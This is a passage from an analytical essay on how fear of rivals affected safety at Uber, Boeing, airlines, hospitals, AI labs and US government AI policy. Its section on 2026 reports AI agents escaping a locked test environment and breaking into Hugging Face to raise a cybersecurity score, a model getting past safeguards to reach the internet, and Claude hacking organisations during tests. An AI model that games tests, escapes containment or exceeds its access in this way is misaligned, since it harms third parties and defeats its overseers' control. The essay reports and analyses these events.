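| Delay emergency braking, and brake hard only if that would prevent a collision | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres | The car did not brake hard to soften the impact | Uber removed the delay and allowed braking to soften an impact |
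| Turn off Volvo's automatic braking in self-driving mode | The two systems' radars and brake commands could conflict | In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations | Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on |
| Use one operator instead of two | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars | Nobody else was watching the road or the operator | Uber went back to two operators |

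Uber's self-driving unit also had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, doubled as safety manager. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It did not list competition, so any link between the crash and Kalanick's fear is an inference.

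The change to one operator is the decision most plausibly linked to competition. With the same staff, Uber could keep up to twice as many cars on the road and collect data faster. However, Fortune (2019) notes that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators. Cruise faced the same competition, so competition alone did not force Uber to use one. The decision on Volvo's braking had a technical reason, though Uber solved the problem within nine months once it had to.

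The timing also weakens the link. Kalanick resigned in June 2017, and Dara Khosrowshahi replaced him at the end of August. Uber removed the second operators in September and October, so Kalanick's statements cannot show what Uber's leaders believed when they made that decision. Uber still faced competition. Business Insider's *Waymo started a war with Uber, and it could be Uber's downfall* describes how Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened a public trial in the Phoenix area, where Uber was also testing. But The New York Times reported after the crash that Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving unit, and that its staff wanted to give him a smooth ride on a planned visit. If so, the staff may have worried as much about what Khosrowshahi would decide as about Waymo.

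After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, a long delay for a company in a race. It then resumed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45. Even a company that cares only about finishing first has a reason to prevent accidents that would stop its programme.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

The influence of a rival is easier to date at Boeing. The main source is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. The following month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines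 on the 737. He expected Boeing to design a new small airliner instead.

That spring, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By August, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. Albaugh's statement in January makes it unlikely that Boeing had already settled on this plan, so the call probably changed the decision. The plan was also attractive because of its cost, which one industry analyst put at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Losing American would have hurt Boeing badly, but Boeing had many other customers, so this is a case of a company that feared losing a market rather than going out of business.

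Airbus had also chosen new engines, so that choice did not have to make the aircraft dangerous. The trouble began with Boeing's second aim, which was for pilots who already flew the 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training. This would save airlines money and make the aircraft easier to sell. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of 1 million dollars per aircraft if its pilots needed such training.

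The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added a software function called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, to avoid stricter certification and more training. Boeing did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed.

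MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A Boeing engineer raised concerns about this in 2015. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

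On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died.

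The committee's staff attributed only some of these failures to competition. They linked pressure to match the A320neo with efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. They treated Boeing's mistaken assumptions about MCAS and pilots, and its concealment of information, as separate problems. They also criticised a system in which Boeing employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf and FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts. An unfinished FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the rules, which suggests that the rules were inadequate.

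Other evidence also suggests causes besides competition with Airbus. In 2013 battery fires grounded Boeing's 787, and the NTSB later found weak FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions in that programme too. Boeing was not short of money either. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent 60.5 billion dollars on dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Some current and former employees blamed a cultural change after Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, when financial goals began to take priority over engineering.

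Fear of Airbus is therefore a good explanation for Boeing's decision to update the 737 and for part of the pressure to avoid pilot training, but a poor one for MCAS's reliance on one sensor. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both. Boeing's KC-46 military tanker, developed in the same years, had a version of MCAS that compared two sensors. Boeing had beaten Airbus's parent company to the tanker contract, so competition with Airbus did not always lead it to rely on one sensor.

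### Airlines with less money

Two famous cases cannot show how often commercial pressure reduces safety, because nobody investigates the companies that took similar risks and had no crash. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose used data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's operating margin (its operating profit as a share of revenue) predicted its accidents the following year. The time lag matters because an accident can itself reduce profits. Her statistical model, designed for counts of rare events, also accounted for how much each airline flew and for differences in its operations.

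One study found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. It estimated that an increase in an airline's margin from 5 to 10 percent was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents. The effect is modest, and the study does not show which safety measures the poorer airlines had cut.

Other studies disagree about how general the pattern is. An earlier study of US airlines by Devra Golbe found no significant link between profits and safety. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) extended the analysis to 2002 and again found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, with a stronger link among small regional carriers. Peter Madsen (2013) found that accidents and incidents were most likely when airlines were close to their profit targets. One explanation is that a small saving on safety can determine whether an airline meets its target only when its profits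 are close to that target.

None of this measures fear of a rival, since a recession or a rise in fuel prices can make an airline poor without any competitor threatening it. Financial distress leaves a company unable to pay for maintenance or training, and lending it money could help. A company that fears a rival may have plenty of money but be unwilling to accept delays. Boeing could have paid for simulator training and Uber for second operators, so a loan would have changed neither decision. Researchers could look for this difference in which safety measures companies cut. Financial distress should lead to cuts wherever they save money, while racing a rival should lead to cuts where safety causes delay.

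More competition did not make American flying more dangerous overall. After 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes, airlines competed much harder, yet accident rates continued to fall. Better technology was part of the reason, and the FAA kept enforcing safety rules.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition can improve safety if customers can see how safe a product is and would suffer if it were unsafe. Hospitals in England provide unusually good evidence because the government changed how they competed. In the 1990s they competed partly on price, and buyers could see waiting times but not death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that in more competitive areas, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died. From 2006 the government fixed prices, let patients choose their hospital and published more information about quality. Gaynor,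 Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Critics question whether competition was the cause, since people having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital. The researchers treat heart-attack deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality.

Customers do not always want the safer product. Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied private garages in New York State that tested vehicle emissions. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, because drivers whose cars failed could take their business elsewhere. The drivers knew they were getting a lenient test, but the pollution affected other people.

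The same problem affected Boeing and Uber. Boeing's airline customers could see the price of training but not the weakness in MCAS. Herzberg was not Uber's customer, so she could not have protected herself by choosing a more careful company.

Insurers and investors can provide some of the missing pressure to be safe. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that airlines' share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault but not after other crashes, and that higher insurance premiums accounted for part of the loss. This gives airlines a reason to be careful, but it works best where accidents are frequent enough for insurers to estimate the risk, and a new technology has no accident record to estimate from.

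Regulators can act before an accident if they require companies to show how they manage risk. When Uber was testing in Tempe, federal safety reports on self-driving cars were voluntary and nobody evaluated them. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. In December 2016, California cancelled the registrations of Uber's test cars because Uber had refused to apply for a permit, and Uber then moved test cars to Arizona. Arizona required no application for tests with an operator on board, so Uber could avoid California's stricter rules and keep testing.

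## How have AI companies acted when they feared being overtaken?

For most of their history, the leading AI companies have faced few rules as binding as those for airliners, so the best evidence of how they respond to rivals comes from their own emails, policies and release dates. That record begins with a group of founders who feared Google.

### A laboratory to beat Google

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, the best-known laboratory pursuing AGI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. OpenAI was announced that December. In February 2016, in a discussion of researchers' pay, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme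 mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, are unusually good evidence of what the founders believed, because they were private and Altman's came before the decision. Altman did want Musk's support, though, so he had reason to appeal to a worry Musk already had. The founders could easily document Google's strength in talent, money and computers, but they were guessing about character when they believed that Google, or DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, would use AGI to dominate everyone else.

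In September 2017, two other OpenAI founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his concern about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". They said that for the same reason they did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

OpenAI's founders hoped that a second laboratory would make AGI safer, but they also added a competitor, which usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff later added another competitor when they left to found Anthropic. Nobody can say whether Google would have been more careful without competitors, but its behaviour before it had a serious rival in chatbots offers some evidence.

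### Google after ChatGPT

Google showed a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but let only a limited number of people try it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google employees asked whether their company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google faced far more "reputational risk" than a small start-up, according to CNBC.

Google became less cautious within weeks. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 that a company presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept in releasing products. It also described a "green lane" for faster reviews of whether new AI products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

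In April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees testing Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led a team reviewing the ethics of Google's products, had overruled colleagues who judged Bard unready. Gennai replied that she had added to her colleagues' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental release. Google said that responsible AI remained a priority.

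The presentation, made at the time, records a change in Google's attitude to risk, though its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not issued a code red himself. The green lane is the strongest sign that the change reached safety reviews. Competition from OpenAI also put other pressures on Google, as Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and investors wanted to see Google's response.

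Google had good reason to think that chatbots could take business from its search engine, but it held more than $100 billion in cash and securities, so it had much less reason to think that a few more months of testing would be fatal. Haste also hurt the company. After a Bard advertisement contained a factual error about a telescope, the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google's leaders were overreacting if they thought the company could not survive a short delay. If they only wanted to protect its reputation for leading in AI, releasing Bard was an ordinary commercial gamble, and the likely harm from a chatbot of that period was modest.

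### Days instead of months

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google's conference. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

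Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned that week and complained that safety had come second to products. In the company's reply, reproduced in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, Altman and Brockman promised rigorous testing. They wrote that they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety standard for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

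In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model, before its planned release. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April.

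The change in schedule is better documented than its cause. Automation can shorten a test, and a model that resembles its predecessor may need less study than GPT-4 did. But automated tests mainly find what their designers already know to look for, so they don't fully replace the months of human testing that uncovered unexpected abilities. For GPT-4o, the date of Google's conference and reports from inside OpenAI make rivalry a plausible reason for the hurry. For o3, the evidence that rivalry was the reason comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published the original test schedule for comparison.

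OpenAI did not always put speed first. In July 2025 it postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, even though Chinese companies were releasing strong models of this kind. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were out.

### The alarm over Gemini

Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025, three years after ChatGPT had alarmed the company. Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI in turn, because it beat OpenAI's models on many common tests. In a memo at the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He postponed advertising, shopping and health assistants, and a personal news service called Pulse. The Verge reported that OpenAI had also brought forward its next model, GPT-5.2, which it released on 11 December.

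Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the alarm had helped focus resources on ChatGPT but was not why GPT-5.2 came out that week, since the company had worked on it for many months. Altman said on the day of the release that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than he had feared.

This case has the clearest written record of fear but the weakest evidence that safety suffered. The projects that Altman is known to have delayed were commercial, and no published schedule shows that OpenAI shortened its safety tests. A frightened company can move faster by dropping side projects, which costs it revenue but need not endanger anyone. His later remark suggests that he had overestimated the threat, though he could not have known that when he wrote the memo.

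### Policies that depend on a competitor

On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. It announced that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

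From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. The company loosened the policy further in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* quotes Anthropic's new promise to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

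| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What matters about the rival | It has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It is close behind, or ahead |
| How outsiders could check | By examining the released system | With difficulty, since the test is what Anthropic believes about its lead |
| What the company may then do | Adjust its safeguards, subject to the conditions above | Continue instead of delaying |

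OpenAI's provision requires evidence of a rival's actions, whereas Anthropic's depends on the rival's position and so could apply even if the rival were just as careful. If several closely matched laboratories adopted Anthropic's provision, none would have to delay, although close races are usually the most dangerous in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

The case for such conditions is that a careful company which stops alone may let a careless one shape the future. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates this with a laboratory that thinks AGI would turn out well 80 percent of the time if it built the system quickly, and 60 percent if a rival did. If each is equally likely to finish first, the chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. A delay might raise the laboratory's own figure to 90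 percent but make it less likely to finish first. If its chance of finishing first fell to 40 percent, the delay would raise the chance of a good outcome to 72 percent. If it fell to 25 percent, the delay would lower the chance of a good outcome to 67.5 percent.

The argument depends on the judgement that the rival is less safe. If the rival's figure were also 80 percent, the delay would help no matter how far it set the laboratory back. A company that underrates its rivals' precautions will therefore see too many occasions to use its exemption, and Anthropic's wording leaves the judgement of those precautions to the company itself.

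A second objection also applies to OpenAI's provision. If one company loosens its safeguards because a rival has, a third can cite both as a reason to do the same. Each may correctly say that it has added little to the existing danger and is still more careful than the worst developer, but the standard they share falls towards that of the one company they all distrust. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge such a change publicly would at least let outsiders see this happen.

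Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the pressure they describe. He told Axios that they had spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law would remove the reason for these conditions because it would also bind the rival.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise would require OpenAI to trust a competitor's values, which its founders had been unwilling to do with DeepMind.

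### OpenAI stops some of its training

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

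OpenAI paused part of its work. It explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning (training with rewards) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

Six days later OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Altman also told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Less training could have freed chips for customers, which would be a commercial reason to pause, but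 there is no evidence that Altman had this in mind.

In late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, describes this as safety and security work done "at a real competitive cost", but does not mention what prompted it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause followed an incident in which an internal model got past safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

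On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' safety concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour. This was probably a bigger sacrifice than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a finished product that rivals would have had to respond to.

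### Joint calls for a slower pace

Most public appeals in 2026 asked for shared restraint. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. In late July, frontier lab employees petitioned Washington in "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI had helped to word. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories asked for the tools to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet.

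Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had cooperated so devotedly that he feared what more capable ones could do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

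He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits among their own companies, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and supported the evaluators. That month, Altman also told the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control (Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*).

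Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators can make hidden progress visible to rivals, but this works only if companies show the evaluators enough. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and another company for letting evaluators in but concludes that they have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Fear of competitors therefore limits the outside evaluations that were meant to reduce that fear.

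Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI published its own figures despite their value to competitors, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) also notes that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

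### Anthropic's six weeks

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts as people intend. He wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January.

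He argued that six weeks is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. If a Chinese rival were 6 to 12 months behind, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. By METR's estimate, six weeks of work at the new speed is worth about 12 weeks at the old one, so the delay is larger in that sense.

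Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later ones more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these steps as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them.

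Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model for longer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld it from general release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In each of these cases, though, the company continued other work.

| Company and date in 2026 | What it stopped or delayed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
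| Anthropic, February–June | General release of Mythos | Limited access for selected partners from April |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Existing products, and preparation for the release of GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, from late September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Customers' use of released models |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Availability of GPT-6 Astra |
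| Anthropic, November–January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, and sales of existing models |

Neither company claimed to have stopped, and Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, during the delay. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects would make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. He wrote in his second essay that a halt was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Fear of losing to a rival still limited how far he was willing to slow down.

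### Why did they slow down?

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. It paused training after the attack on Hugging Face and again after a model gained unauthorised access to the internet. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model had done. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI suspended 25 percent of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on securing its systems. A company that had already planned to slow down would be less likely to do so this suddenly.

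Incidents also influenced Anthropic, although Amodei said none had caused the November delay. In September he had cited the Hugging Face attack and urged every company to act as though it had happened to them. Anthropic had its own reason to do so, because Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, as the company disclosed in July.

Governments forced some delays that might otherwise look like restraint. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. No public order required the pauses in August, September or November. The companies may still have hoped to influence future laws. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") points out that the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027,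 and Amodei's essay was mainly a proposal for legislation. That timing may explain why he published when he did, but it explains the delay less well, because Anthropic had told investors about the delay on 26 October, before the election.

A proposal that binds the whole industry could also help the companies that wrote it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. But even sincere leaders may prefer rules that suit them. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. It would have let a court halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state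 rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote in his essay that states should largely remain free to make such rules.

The companies faced public pressure from protesters, politicians and their own employees. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes employees at both companies who reportedly feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. Employees may have had the most influence, because a laboratory falls behind when it loses its researchers to a competitor. If so, fear of a rival also gave the companies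 a reason to be cautious.

A commercial motive would explain more in Anthropic's case than in the others. The company listed its shares on 19 November, and on the day of the essay they closed 15.9 percent higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may have caused little of the rise. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings tend to come near a product launch or financing event. That pattern is weak evidence, because if a company has a launch or deal every three weeks, anything it publishes will fall within 11 days of one.

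Anthropic's share prospectus is evidence that the delay happened, and it weakens the claim that the delay was a marketing device. In the prospectus, the company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement would have exposed it to legal action. But nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. An embedded evaluator with access to the schedule from before the decision could settle this.

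Concern about safety is hard to separate from these other motives because a company can have several at once. It best explains the steps that put the company at a disadvantage and brought little publicity at the time, such as the four months without a general release of Mythos and the transfer of engineers who would otherwise have made the next model more capable. A stronger test of Anthropic's motives may come in January, if its security is still not good enough and a competitor has just released a better model. Amodei would then have to choose between keeping his promise to extend the delay and protecting the company's lead, as its policy allows.

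## How has fear of a rival state shaped government decisions about AI?

According to Amodei, how long American companies can slow down depends on their lead over China. Governments can widen or narrow that lead, and they also decide which tests companies and armed forces must run. US officials often cite China to justify their AI policy, but the policy itself has varied. Some decisions reduced testing, some delayed American models, and some let China buy more chips.

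### From DeepSeek to "Winning the Race"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In a 2026 podcast, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, recalled that the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's "Sputnik moment" and that suddenly everyone was saying China had caught up. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

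On the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the panic over it, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This was the biggest change to federal safety rules that month. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, and the alarm over DeepSeek came too late to explain it, though a general fear of China may have contributed.

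After the alarm, officials tightened controls on chips and then loosened them. In April 2025 they required a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. In July they agreed to let sales resume.

That month the White House also published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Under the plan, agencies were to remove rules that hindered AI, speed up permits for data centres and consider withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. They were also to test the most capable models for national security risks and fund research on how AI systems work and how to control them. An agency could therefore cite the race to justify either less testing or more.

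David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued for speed by saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and in January 2026 the government approved exports of the H200, one of the company's best chips, to China. 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing down, thinks this inconsistency weakens the race argument, and notes that The New York Times found Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. Sacks says ethics officials approved his position.

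One strategic argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But someone who believed that a single month could decide the contest would need strong evidence that this dependence outweighed the benefit China got from the chips. Fear of China explains officials' statements about safety rules better than their decisions on exports.

### Faster weapons and fewer testers

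The armed forces have gone further in putting speed ahead of caution. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies justify rushing AI into military use with an unsubstantiated story of an arms race and speculative fears of existential risk. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants military AI systems to meet the kind of standards long applied to nuclear systems.

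Its technical objection is that the AI companies' preferred tests do not normally establish how often a system will fail in real use. Traditional military testing checks whether a system is reliable enough for a particular task. The companies favour capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Establishing a failure rate takes a great many trials. If a targeting system makes no mistakes in 300 realistic trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident only that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses, they would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

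The institute also warns that lower standards may put the United States at a disadvantage against China, because unreliable systems endanger the side that uses them. If so, rushing such systems into service is an overreaction even for an official who cares only about winning. This argument is persuasive whether or not the arms race is real, since a capable enemy would make reliable weapons more valuable. The institute's complaint about existential fears is less convincing as a general explanation, because many people with those fears want AI development to slow down.

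In his department's AI strategy of January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth described military AI as a race in which speed wins, and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He ordered officials to make new commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. He also ordered them to include "any lawful use" in contracts, the demand at the centre of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

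The strategy documents a belief and a change in the rules, but it is weaker evidence about practice, because people who are allowed to skip a test may still run it. Hegseth had already reduced the department's ability to test in May 2025, when he removed about half the staff of the office that independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. He said this would save money and remove duplication, so fear of China may have had little to do with it. The department's 2026 request for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems is also hard to attribute to that fear, because the success of drones in Ukraine would have been a reason to buy them even without a Chinese threat.

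### Mythos and the refusal to pause

In 2026, fear of what rivals might do with American models began to hold those models back. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on technology and national security, told ChinaTalk that the release of Anthropic's Mythos caused "a sea change in Washington on AI policy". An executive order followed, but it was weaker than people had expected. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes how the government then suddenly stopped foreigners, including some of Anthropic's employees, from using the company's best models in June. The government soon reversed the decision.

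Officials who blocked a release for security reasons still refused to consider a general slowdown. On 8 September, four days before Amodei published his call for pacing, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he conceded that AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

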